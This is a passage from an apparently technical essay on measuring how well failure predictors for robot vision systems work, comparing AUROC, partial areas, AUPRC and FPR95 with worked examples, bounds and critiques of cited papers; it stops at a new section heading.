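AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. If each correct output in the example is replaced by 99 identical copies, prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. The strips become narrower and more numerous, but the curve keeps its shape and AUROC stays at 0.80. Precision at the threshold of 0.65, however, falls from 80% (4 of 5 alarms) to 3.9% (4 of 103).

AUROC does not depend on how often the vision system fails, which makes it easier to compare results from test sets with different failure rates but hides differences in the failure rate itself. Suppose an engineer replaces a depth network with one that fails ten times as often, and the predictor ranks the new network's outputs as well as it ranked the old one's. AUROC stays the same, but the probability of an undetected failure at the same recall rises tenfold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification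 Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a defect of AUROC and proposes another area, AUGRC, that also reflects how often the underlying model is wrong.

Changing the kind of image in the test set does change AUROC. Suppose the researchers add 45 easy images of open ground, all with correct outputs that score below 0.08. There are now 250 pairs, and the predictor still gets only 5 wrong, so AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.98. The predictor is no better at finding failures, because to catch the hardest one it must still raise false alarms on the same three images. A forest drone's AUROC therefore depends partly on how much open ground the test flights covered.

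*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar situations in simulated control tasks. It compares scores from disturbed and clean episodes at the same time step, so that a detector gets no credit for scores that merely drift as an episode goes on.

AUROC also stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, as *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes for medical tests. Squaring all ten scores in the example preserves their ranking, but if the robot's threshold stays at 0.65, only the top three images exceed it (their squared scores are 0.94, 0.83 and 0.71), and recall falls from 80% to 40%. Something similar could happen in use if a dirty lens or a winter sun lowered every score. AUROC on the new images could be as high as before, even though the robot missed most of the failures at its old threshold.

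### Equal areas and crossing curves

Two predictors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the threshold a robot needs. For example, in the earlier run with 1,000 failures and 99,000 correct outputs, predictor P could give its highest scores to 990 correct outputs, followed by all 1,000 failures and then the other correct outputs. Predictor Q could rank 990 failures first, then all the correct outputs, then the remaining 10 failures.

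| False-alarm rate allowed | Recall of P | Recall of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two failure predictors, P and Q, both have an AUROC of 0.99. P gives 1% of correct outputs a higher failure score than any failure, and Q gives 1% of failures a lower score than any correct output. Each therefore misorders 1% of the pairs made up of one failure and one correct output. Their ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If recall must exceed 99%, P can achieve it with false alarms on 1% of correct outputs, but Q is useless because it can catch the last 1% of failures only by raising an alarm on every correct output too.

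Q would work very well for a robot that could tolerate ten undetected failures per run, because it raises no false alarms. P raises 990 false alarms per run, or about 356 an hour, which could be too many for a drone. Neither predictor would work for a robot that needed both nearly perfect recall and only a few false alarms an hour.

If one predictor's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, it has the higher AUROC and is better at every threshold, which Sameni calls global dominance. When the curves cross, each predictor is better over only part of the range, and AUROC can't show which is better at a given threshold. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues make the same point about medical tests in *A non parametric method for the comparison of partial areas*, and add that doctors would never use some points on the curves because recall there is too low or the false-alarm rate is too high.

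P and Q are made-up examples, but averages can also hide poor performance in practice. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) studies language models that detect unsafe or false text. It reports that letting them reason before answering improves their accuracy but can lower their recall at very low false-alarm rates.

### Bounds on the false-alarm rate

The AUROC still rules out some combinations of recall and false-alarm rate. Let A be the AUROC, and let F be the false-alarm rate at the threshold that gives recall r. The ROC curve passes through the point (F, r) and never falls from left to right.

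To the left of F, the curve can be no higher than r, and to the right it can be no higher than 1. The area is therefore at most rF + (1 − F), which equals 1 − F(1 − r). The curve could also be as low as 0 on the left, but it must be at least r on the right, so the area is at least r(1 − F). Together:

r(1 − F) ≤ A ≤ 1 − F(1 − r)

Sameni derives these limits to bound AUROC when one operating point is known. Van den Hout (2003), in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*, and Stein, in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, solve the same problem. The example predictor, with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.855 to 0.995.

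Solving the inequalities for F gives what a reader of a published AUROC needs:

1 − A/r ≤ F ≤ (1 − A)/(1 − r)

The table shows the range of possible false-alarm rates. A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.

| AUROC | At 90% recall | At 95% recall | At 99% recall | At 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0–100% | 5.3–100% | 9.1–100% | 9.9–100% |
| 0.95 | 0–50% | 0–100% | 4.0–100% | 4.9–100% |
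| 0.99 | 0–10% | 0–20% | 0–100% | 0.9–100% |
| 0.999 | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–10% | 0–100% |
| 0.9999 | 0–0.1% | 0–0.2% | 0–1% | 0–10% |
| 0.99999 | 0–0.01% | 0–0.02% | 0–0.1% | 0–1% |

A predictor with an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in most papers, can have a false-alarm rate as high as 20% at 95% recall. For the example robot, that could mean about 7,100 false alarms an hour. At 99.9% recall, the false-alarm rate can be anywhere from 0.9% to 100%.

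These extremes are possible. A predictor can get arbitrarily close to the 20% by ranking slightly less than 95% of failures above all correct outputs, and the rest just below the top fifth of correct outputs. It would get about 5% × 20% = 1% of the pairs wrong, for an AUROC of about 0.99.

The lower limits let engineers reject some predictors from AUROC alone, provided the test images represent those the robot will meet. If a robot needs 99% recall with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, A must be at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, so engineers can reject any predictor with a lower AUROC. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* has an AUROC of 0.539, so at 95% recall its false-alarm rate would be at least 43%, whatever the shape of its curve.

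Accepting a predictor on its AUROC requires a much higher value, at least 0.9999, to guarantee the same target. A strong predictor is likely to fall between 0.98 and 0.9999, where AUROC can't show whether it meets the target. Guaranteeing at most 1% false alarms at 99.9% recall requires an AUROC of 0.99999, and guaranteeing about one false alarm an hour at that recall requires 0.99999997.

Few test sets could show an AUROC that high. If a test set contains 1,000 failures and the predictor ranks one of them below every correct output, AUROC can be no higher than 0.999. That predictor might have 99.9% recall with no false alarms, but the AUROC alone would not be enough to prove it.

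### Curves that bend only one way

The bounds above allow for very odd curves, such as Q's, which is flat almost all the way across and then jumps. Van den Hout and Stein both obtain tighter bounds by assuming that the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. A curve has this shape when a higher score always means a higher chance of failure.

A concave curve lies on or above the straight lines from (0, 0) to (F, r) and from (F, r) to (1, 1). The area under those lines is (1 + r − F)/2. Since A must be at least this large:

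F ≥ 1 + r − 2A

For the upper limit, a concave curve also lies on or below some straight line through (F, r). That line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the square, and the area under the curve can't include the triangle. If the line has slope m, the triangle's area is (mF + 1 − r)²/2m. This is smallest when m = (1 − r)/F, where it equals 2F(1 − r). So A is at most 1 − 2F(1 − r), and:

F ≤ (1 − A)/(2(1 − r))

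This is half the earlier limit. It holds only when it is at most one half, because otherwise the line would reach the right edge of the square before the top. When it exceeds one half, the limit is instead 1 − (1 − r)/(2(1 − A)).

The next table compares these limits for an AUROC of 0.99. The values in the last column hold if the scores of failures and of correct outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Sameni gives the formula relating AUROC to the distance between these curves.

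| Recall | Any curve | Concave curve | Two equal bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0–10% | 0–5% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0–20% | 0–10% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 0–100% | 1–50% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 0.9–100% | 1.9–95% | 42% |

Even if the scores for failures and correct outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.99 would raise a false alarm on 42% of correct outputs in order to catch 99.9% of failures.

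The worst case for a concave curve is also quite plausible. Suppose a predictor separates 98% of failures perfectly from correct outputs, but the other 2% have the same distribution of scores as correct outputs. Glare that misleads both the vision system and the predictor could cause this. When the predictor compares one of those 2% with a correct output, it ranks the pair wrongly half the time, so its AUROC is 0.99. To reach 99.9% recall, it has to catch 95% of that 2%, and since it can't tell them from correct outputs, it must also raise an alarm on 95% of correct outputs.

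Real ROC curves may not be concave. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) notes that measured curves quite commonly dip below the diagonal near one end, which a concave curve can't do. A dip near the top right, the part of the curve that matters for high recall, means that some failures score lower than typical correct outputs. Researchers can draw the smallest concave curve that lies above the measured one and compute its area. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) warns that this inflates performance, although the classifier can be modified so that it really has the concave curve. The tighter bounds would then apply only to the modified predictor.

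### The case against ranking metrics

The bounds support a general argument against using AUROC, or any ranking metric, as evidence of safety. A robot operates at one threshold, so its safety depends on recall and the false-alarm rate at that threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds and doesn't determine either rate at any one of them, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the robot is safe.

Defenders of AUROC can reply that nobody knows the threshold while a method is in development. A group that invents a failure predictor can't know whether it will run on a drone that can hover or a car that has to brake in traffic. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, recommend AUROC for comparing methods at this stage because it rewards every corrected ranking mistake equally, and without a use in mind there's no reason to value one correction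 over another. Traub and colleagues agree, and warn that recall at a single false-alarm rate can mislead about a method's general ability.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which is a good reason to report it in a methods paper. But researchers usually know something about the threshold even at that stage. No robot could work with false alarms on half of its images, yet half of AUROC's weight falls on false-alarm rates above 50%, and only 1% falls on rates below 1%.

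Researchers disagree about whether such an average means anything in practice. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that AUROC corresponds to an expected loss if the operator chooses what share of cases to flag, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Flores and colleagues think AUROC suits decisions with a quota of uncertain size, such as who gets an intensive-care bed when the number of free beds varies. A robot has no such quota because it can raise an alarm on any image regardless of the others, although battery life may limit how many alarms a drone can handle.

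The statistician David Hand has a deeper objection. Flores and colleagues restate a result of his that applies when scores are accurate failure probabilities. Let R(c) be the expected cost at threshold c when a false alarm costs c and a missed failure costs 1 − c, so that R(c) = c(1 − π)F + (1 − c)π(1 − r), with F and r taken at that threshold and π the prevalence. Then:

AUROC = 1 − (average of R(s) over all images) / (2π(1 − π))

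where s is the predictor's own score for each image. AUROC therefore uses the predictor's scores to decide how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. Suppose 20% of outputs are failures. A predictor that can't tell images apart gives each one a score of 0.2, which amounts to treating a missed failure as four times as costly as a false alarm. A sharper predictor might give most images a score of 0.01, and for those images the ratio would be 99 to 1. The relative cost should come from the robot and its surroundings, and should be the same for both predictors.

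In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) call AUROC "fundamentally incoherent" for this reason. Their H measure instead applies one distribution of relative costs to every classifier. That makes comparisons fairer, but the H measure still averages over many costs, so it doesn't determine the missed-failure and false-alarm rates at a given threshold either.

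Averaging has a statistical advantage because it uses all the data. In the example run, each of the 99 million pairs of a failure and a correct output affects AUROC. The threshold for 99.9% recall depends on only one or two of the lowest-scoring failures, so changing one failure in the test set could greatly change the measured false-alarm rate. The advantage is smaller than 99 million pairs would suggest, since neighbouring images look alike. AUROC will still usually vary less between test sets than that false-alarm rate, but it doesn't measure what the safety argument needs.

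P and Q prove that an average doesn't fix the value at one threshold. AUROC does carry over from a test set to a robot with a different failure rate, but so do recall and the false-alarm rate, since each concerns only failures or only correct outputs. Independence from prevalence is therefore a reason to prefer AUROC to accuracy or precision, but not to recall and the false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold. A better argument for AUROC is that when one predictor's curve is above another's everywhere, the one with the higher AUROC is the better choice for every robot. Researchers have to look at the curves to know whether this is the case, though, and the better predictor may still not be good enough.

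Traub and colleagues use measures that cover many thresholds to develop and compare methods, and measures at a fixed threshold to judge a system in use. This seems right, and some recent robotics papers already report both. *SAFE* reports AUROC first, then recall, false-alarm rate and average detection time at a threshold set by its calibration procedure. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses AUROC as its main measure of discrimination and reports delay and errors at a threshold separately, because they measure different things.

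AUROC becomes a problem when engineers carry it over from a methods paper into a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains recall and the false-alarm rate clearly, then offers AUROC as a single metric that captures the relationship between them. A safety case is about a system in use, so engineers should report the two rates themselves.

### Areas under part of the curve

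Full AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use. Partial AUROC can exclude them by measuring only the area under the ROC curve between two false-alarm rates. This area is usually divided by the width of the range so that a perfect predictor scores 1. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example in which the classifier with the higher full AUROC has the lower partial area between false-alarm rates of 10% and 20%.

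Partial AUROC can give much stronger guarantees than full AUROC. The partial area from 0 to a false-alarm rate β is the average recall over that range. Recall is highest at β, so a partial area of at least r guarantees that the predictor reaches recall r at a false-alarm rate of β or less. For example, a partial area of 0.999 from 0 to 1% guarantees 99.9% recall with at most 1% false alarms, whereas the full AUROC would have to be 0.99999 to guarantee the same. The partial-area test is still stricter than necessary, because a predictor can reach 99.9% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate even if its recall is much lower at smaller false-alarm rates.

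*AUPIMO* (2024), a measure for systems that find anomalies in images, covers only false-alarm rates between 0.001% and 0.01%. For the example robot, that range means roughly one false alarm every three hours to one every 17 minutes, which is about what a drone might tolerate. But *AUPIMO* counts pixels, and even a small set of images contains a great many pixels. If researchers applied the same range to whole images in the example run, the result would depend on only about 9 of the 99,000 correct outputs.

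The choice of range can also determine which predictor scores higher. For false-alarm rates up to 1%, P has a partial area of 0 and Q has 0.99. In *A Receiver Operating Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic Tests*, Jiang and colleagues (1996) instead restrict the area to high recall, because they consider the full area meaningless for medical tests that must miss very few cases. For recall above 99%, P has a partial area of 0.99 and Q has 0. To report a partial area, a researcher must therefore choose which error rates matter, which is part of the decision that AUROC was supposed to avoid.

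Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, count only the area where recall is above a floor and the false-alarm rate is below a ceiling. They also show a case in which the usual partial area ranks two curves in the wrong order because it includes area beneath the recall floor. With a recall floor of 99.5% and a false-alarm ceiling of 2%, P fills half of the permitted region and Q fills none of it.

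This version is the closest to what a safety argument needs, because any area above zero means that at least one threshold meets both limits. But an engineer who knows both limits can check directly whether the curve enters the region. The size of the area then adds only a rough indication of the margin.

Some researchers doubt that partial areas are an improvement. *The partial area under the summary ROC curve*, a paper on combining several studies of a medical test, finds that partial areas are more sensitive than the full area to differences between the studies and make tests harder to compare. It concludes that the full area is preferable on balance. Flores and colleagues object that attempts to use only part of the curve have not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions and costs. Both objections matter more to researchers comparing methods than to engineers who already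 have limits to meet.

### The precision-recall area

The other common fix replaces the false-alarm rate with precision, the share of alarms that are true. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and AUPRC is the area under it. Researchers often approximate AUPRC by average precision, which is the mean of the precisions calculated at each failure going down the ranking. In the ten-image example, the precisions are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.625, so average precision is 0.84.

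Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the failure rate. Replacing each correct output with 99 copies lowers average precision from 0.84 to 0.42. A predictor that ranks images at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the failure rate, so a score of 0.5 would be no better than chance for a robot arm that fails on half its runs, but far better than chance for a drone that fails on 1% of images. Researchers can't compare AUPRC across test sets with such different failure rates.

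Many papers recommend AUPRC when one class is much rarer than the other, as failures are on any robot reliable enough to use. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, states that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance because the many normal samples may dominate it. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers using language models and found 424 claiming in general that AUPRC is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

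McDermott and colleagues also prove the claim is wrong in general. AUROC equals one minus the average false-alarm rate, taken at the score of each failure. AUPRC uses the same false-alarm rates but divides each by the share of all images that score above that failure. This share is small when the failure's score is high, so ranking mistakes among the highest scores count much more in AUPRC than mistakes among the lowest.

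Among the ten images, swapping the third and fourth would correct a mistake near the top of the ranking, and swapping the seventh and eighth would correct one near the bottom. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.04. The swap near the top raises average precision by 0.05, and the one near the bottom raises it by less than 0.02. But if the robot has to catch all five failures, only the swap near the bottom reduces the false-alarm rate, from 60% to 40%.

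On the example run, average precision is 0.31 for P and 0.99 for Q, even though Q can't find the last ten failures at any usable threshold. McDermott and colleagues accordingly recommend AUROC over AUPRC when missed cases do more harm, and AUPRC when false positives do, as when chemists choose a few candidate molecules for expensive experiments. AUROC weights all ranking mistakes equally, so it doesn't favour performance at high recall, but unlike AUPRC it doesn't favour performance at low recall either.

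*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) attributes part of the confusion to conflating how rare an event is with how harmful an error is. The rarity of failures doesn't determine how bad it is to miss one. AUPRC also tends to be lower than AUROC when failures are rare because the two measure different things, though the lower value can make AUPRC look more trustworthy.

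Precision still matters to a pilot who has to respond to the alarms. P's average precision is low because its false alarms outnumber its true ones over much of the ranking. An engineer can get the same information, without averaging, from the precision at the chosen threshold, calculated for the prevalence expected in use. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, reports AUPRC for its raw scores. It also reports the two numbers a safety engineer would look at first, which are recall and the share of normal steps that raise no alarm, both at its calibrated threshold.

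Choosing a predictor by AUPRC can also favour conditions where failures are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% positive cases in one and 1% in the other, and repeatedly adjusted a model's ranking to improve its overall AUPRC. The group with more positive cases benefited most, and in the more realistic of two procedures, AUROC in the other group fell. When they adjusted the ranking to improve overall AUROC, both groups gained. In tests on four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive cases, and the bias toward the group with the higher rate grew as the difference in rates increased. For a drone whose depth network fails on 5% of images at dusk and 1% at midday, choosing by AUPRC could therefore favour a predictor that works well at dusk but worse at midday, when the drone may do most of its flying.

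## The false-alarm rate at a fixed recall

An engineer who knows what recall a robot needs can read the false-alarm rate at that recall from the ROC curve instead of using an area metric. Researchers usually fix recall at 95% and call the result FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. Most papers on detecting unfamiliar images report a single-threshold metric, typically FPR95, alongside AUROC, according to *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023).

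### Reading the rate off the curve

FPR95 is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is just low enough for at least 95% of failures to raise one. On an ROC plot, it is the false-alarm rate where the curve first reaches 95% recall. In the ten-image example, recall jumps from 80% to 100% at a threshold of 0.33, where the false-alarm rate, and so FPR95, is 60%. A predictor that scores images at random has an FPR95 of about 95%.

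At 95% recall, the example robot's predictor raises false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, so its FPR95 is 10%. Suppose its other thresholds give the following rates.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Missed failures per run | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 300 | 1,780 |
| 95% | 10% | 50 | 3,560 |
| 99% | 30% | 10 | 10,700 |
| 99.9% | 70% | 1 | 24,900 |

Each row has the form of a safety requirement because it pairs a miss rate with the resulting false-alarm rate. An AUROC of 0.99 is consistent with any false-alarm rate from 0 to 20% at 95% recall, while FPR95 gives the actual rate. FPR95 is also useful when the robot needs a higher recall, because the ROC curve never falls from left to right and the false-alarm rate at 99% recall is therefore at least FPR95. An engineer can reject a predictor whose FPR95 is already too high, but a low FPR95 isn't enough to accept one.

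The monitor in *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) fails this test. It should raise an alarm when a network that detects road users in lidar scans misses at least one in a corridor ahead of the car. Its input is a set of summaries of the network's internal activations over four successive frames. On 6,019 test frames, 918 of them failures, the best version had an AUROC of 0.704 and an FPR95 of 75.9%. At the threshold that catches 95% of failures, about 18% of its alarms would be true, when 15% of all frames are failures, so an alarm adds almost no information. The paper recommends the monitor only as one source of evidence among several.

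A change can also improve one of the two measures without improving the other. When Yatbaz and colleagues gave a larger version of the monitor four frames instead of one, AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.692, but FPR95 stayed at about 83%.

### Two measures with one name

The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class a paper calls positive. If failures are positive, a false positive is a correct output that raises an alarm, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the predictor misses 5% of failures. If correct outputs are positive, a false positive is a wrong output that raises no alarm, so the robot uses it, and FPR95 is the missed-failure rate when the predictor rejects 5% of correct outputs. On the ROC plot, this second version is the vertical distance from the curve to the top edge at a 5% false-alarm rate.

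The example predictor's scores give both values.

| Positive class | Fixed rate | Rate that FPR95 reports | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5% of failures missed | False-alarm rate | 10% |
| Correct outputs | 5% of correct outputs rejected | Missed-failure rate | 30% |

A reader who mistook the 10% for a missed-failure rate would expect 100 missed failures per run at a 5% false-alarm rate, but there would be 300. AUROC does not reveal the mix-up, because it stays the same when the classes and the order of the scores are both reversed. The two versions agree if the curve is symmetric about the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The ten-image curve is symmetric in this way, so both versions give 60%.

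The choice of which class counts as positive can decide which predictor looks better. Predictor P, which ranks 1% of correct outputs above every failure, has an FPR95 of 1% with failures positive and 0% with correct outputs positive. Predictor Q, which ranks 1% of failures below every correct output, has an FPR95 of 0% with failures positive and 1% with correct outputs positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show the same reversal with two simulated detectors of unfamiliar images that both have an AUROC of 84.7%. When each detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images, the first has a false-alarm rate of 61% and the second has 46%. When each accepts 95% of familiar images, the first misses 46% of unfamiliar images and the second misses 80%.

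Both conventions are in wide use. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is a false-alarm rate, as it is for Yatbaz and colleagues. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat familiar images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, which are misses. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also defines FPR95 this way, but then describes the result as a tendency toward false alarms.

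Some papers on failure prediction report FPR95 without specifying which class is positive. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports an FPR95 of 14.87% for a standard confidence score on handwritten digits. Its main text defines errors as the positive class for an area under the precision-recall curve but doesn't specify a positive class for FPR95. The figure could therefore mean that about 15% of errors go undetected or that about 15% of correct answers raise an alarm. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) doesn't specify the class either.

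Both conventions are valid. Fixing the missed-failure rate makes sense when the robot's safety case limits missed failures, and fixing the false-alarm rate makes sense when the robot's task allows only a limited number of stops. A paper can avoid the confusion by writing out the full metric, such as "false-alarm rate at 95% recall" or "missed-failure rate at a 5% false-alarm rate".

### Where the 95% came from

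The 95% recall level seems to come from a different problem, patch matching, in which software decides whether small pieces of two different photographs show the same physical point. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the measure to earlier papers, including two from 2016 on patch matching. *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (2017) calls FPR95 the standard metric of previous work on a benchmark with 100,000 test pairs, half of which match.

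*Revisiting Binary Local Image Description for Resource Limited Devices* (2021) describes 95% recall as far from the best operating point for matching whole images, where non-matching pairs are very numerous and false matches are harmful. A missed match does little harm in this task, since two photographs usually share many other points.

According to *Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* (2017), a bug in the evaluation code led some papers to report the false discovery rate, the share of claimed matches that are false, instead of FPR95. The mistake was hard to notice because half of the pairs in the balanced benchmark match, which makes the two rates almost equal at low values. A false-positive rate of 2%, for example, corresponds to a false discovery rate of 2.1%. The rates differ far more on the example robot, where 1% of outputs are failures and a false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds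 to a false discovery rate of 91%.

Researchers who adopted the measure for unfamiliar images did not base the 5% miss rate on any particular harm. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a strict threshold at which strong detectors would still differ, and used 95% recall for images but 90% for text. *In or Out?* uses 95% because it is the most common value. These are reasonable grounds for a benchmark, where everyone needs the same level, but they don't establish how many misses a robot can tolerate.

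For the example robot, a 5% miss rate leaves 50 undetected failures per run, or 18 an hour. A better FPR95 does not reduce that number, because the metric holds the miss rate fixed and measures only false alarms. Even a predictor with an FPR95 of zero misses 50 failures per run at that threshold. Its designers can make it safer only by lowering the threshold, and FPR95 gives no upper limit on the false-alarm rate that would result.

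In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, using the false-positive rate at an 80% true-positive rate. They treated correct classifications as the positive class, so the 80% is the share of correct classifications accepted, and the metric is the share of errors missed when the other 20% raise false alarms. They call this false-alarm rate reasonable. No score consistently beat the network's ordinary softmax confidence, and the share of missed errors remained very high on most of the datasets.

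A false-alarm rate of 20% may well be reasonable in a clinic, where the fallback is a doctor who looks at the image again. At the same rate, the example robot would get about 7,100 false alarms an hour. The right level depends on the fallback as well as on the harm of a miss, so a level borrowed from another field is unlikely to fit.

### From 95% to 99.9%

The better of two predictors at 95% recall may be the worse one at the recall a robot needs. Two predictors from the discussion of AUROC, both scoring 0.99, show why. One separates failures from correct outputs perfectly except for a 2% blind spot, and the other's scores follow two equal bell curves.

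| Recall | False-alarm rate with the blind spot | False-alarm rate with bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 98% | 0% | 11% |
| 99% | 50% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 42% |

The predictor with the blind spot has a perfect FPR95, but it would miss about 20 failures per run at any usable threshold, so it is the worse choice for any robot that needs 99% recall. FPR95 can't reveal a blind spot that covers less than 5% of failures, although those failures may be the most important ones for the safety argument.

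Measured false-alarm rates can also converge as recall rises. One version of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor had a lower false-alarm rate than the others at every recall from 70% to 97%. Its rate rose from 24% at 50% recall to 64% at 90%. At 99% recall, every version raised false alarms on 92% to 95% of correct frames, so the best version would have little advantage for anyone who needed that recall.

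Reporting the false-alarm rate at 99.9% recall would address this, but even with 1,000 failures in the test set, that rate depends on only one or two of them. Yatbaz and colleagues' test set has 918 failures, so a single miss brings recall below 99.9%, and 99.9% recall can't be distinguished from 100%.

The next table gives the range that would contain the bell-curve predictor's measured false-alarm rate in 95% of test sets, assuming independent failures and a very large number of correct outputs.

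| Failures in the test set | At 95% recall (true rate 5%) | At 99.9% recall (true rate 42%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2–10% | 7–57% |
| 1,000 | 4–6% | 23–58% |

Two teams that test the same predictor on 100 failures each could publish FPR95 values that differ by a factor of five. The possible range would be wider if the failures came in bursts, because 1,000 failed images from 40 bursts carry less information than 1,000 separate failures.

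Results from real networks vary in a similar way. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* reports means and standard deviations for five methods on a 100-class image set, where the classifier makes over 1,000 errors. The standard deviations are 0.15 to 0.54 percentage points for AUROC and 1.3 to 3.3 points for FPR95. The five FPR95 means lie within four points of one another, so FPR95 can hardly be used to rank the methods.

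Collecting more failures remedies this instability, and the number needed for a safety case depends on the choice of threshold.

### A threshold picked with the answers known

FPR95 requires a threshold that gives exactly 95% recall. Researchers find this threshold using the test set's labels, but a robot's designers have to fix the threshold before the robot sees the images it encounters in deployment.

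Yatbaz and colleagues trained their best monitor three times from different random starting points, and its FPR95 had a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, recall averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the false-alarm rate averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 9 points. The three monitors ranked the frames about equally well, but their scores were on different scales. FPR95 doesn't reflect this difference because it uses a separate threshold for each monitor.

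Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector proposed by Liang and colleagues, on several kinds of unfamiliar images. With a single threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4% of the images in one set of everyday objects, 11% in a set of scenes and 51% in a set of photographed house numbers. If unfamiliar images are the positive class, FPR95 does not show these differences, because the threshold is reset for each set so that recall is always 95%.

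They also used the labels to pick a threshold for the house numbers that made the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal, at 18.5%. Part of the drop in misses from 51% came from allowing more false alarms, up from 5%. But without labelled house numbers, nobody could have known that this trade was needed.

When correct outputs are the positive class, the threshold depends only on correct outputs, which are plentiful, so designers can set it without having seen a failure. They still don't know what the miss rate will be at that threshold for new kinds of failure.

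Test labels can also influence settings other than the threshold. Liang and colleagues chose two other ODIN settings separately for each unfamiliar set, using 1,000 held-out images from that set to minimise FPR95. In one comparison, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images missed from 34.7% to 4.3%. A robot that met an unexpected kind of image would not have settings tuned to it.

### Predicting when a detector misses people

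In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) fixed their threshold in advance. They monitored YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, and counted an image as a failure if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it. Their predictor compares YOLOv8's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It maps both to vectors of 64 numbers and raises an alarm when the angle between the vectors is too large. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found everyone.

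The alarm threshold was set on separate validation photographs so that 5% of the images without a missed person raised an alarm. The same threshold was then applied to 2,693 test photographs and to six collections of unusual images, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad-weather scenes.

Their main measure is the share of people that YOLOv8 finds, counting only the images that raise no alarm. Random alarms would leave this share unchanged.

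| Images | No predictor | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of the six unusual collections | 29.1% | 34.2% |

This is a large gain on ordinary photographs. Three methods that look for unfamiliar images reached only 65.1% to 65.5%, which fits Guérin and colleagues' finding that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors. But those methods had no failure labels to learn from. Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier trained on the same features, and it reached 83.7%, so most of the gain comes from the labels and the combined features.

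Even with the predictor, YOLOv8 misses 15.5% of the people in the images that the system accepts. The other 84.5% is the detector's recall, not the predictor's. Zimmermann and colleagues define an image-level rate for the predictor at the same threshold but don't report it. Their published figures imply that at least 67% of the people YOLOv8 missed were in images that raised an alarm. The figures don't determine what share of the failed images raised an alarm, which is the recall needed for a safety argument.

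The fixed threshold gave much less protection on the unusual images. YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in accepted images, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what the 5% false-alarm rate became there. Their conclusion credits the system with 85% on both ordinary and novel images, but their results table contradicts this. The predictor's AUROC was 80.3% on the unusual images and 92.9% on ordinary photographs. An engineer could not have predicted from either number that the gain in people found would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5.

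## Risk-coverage curves and the areas under them

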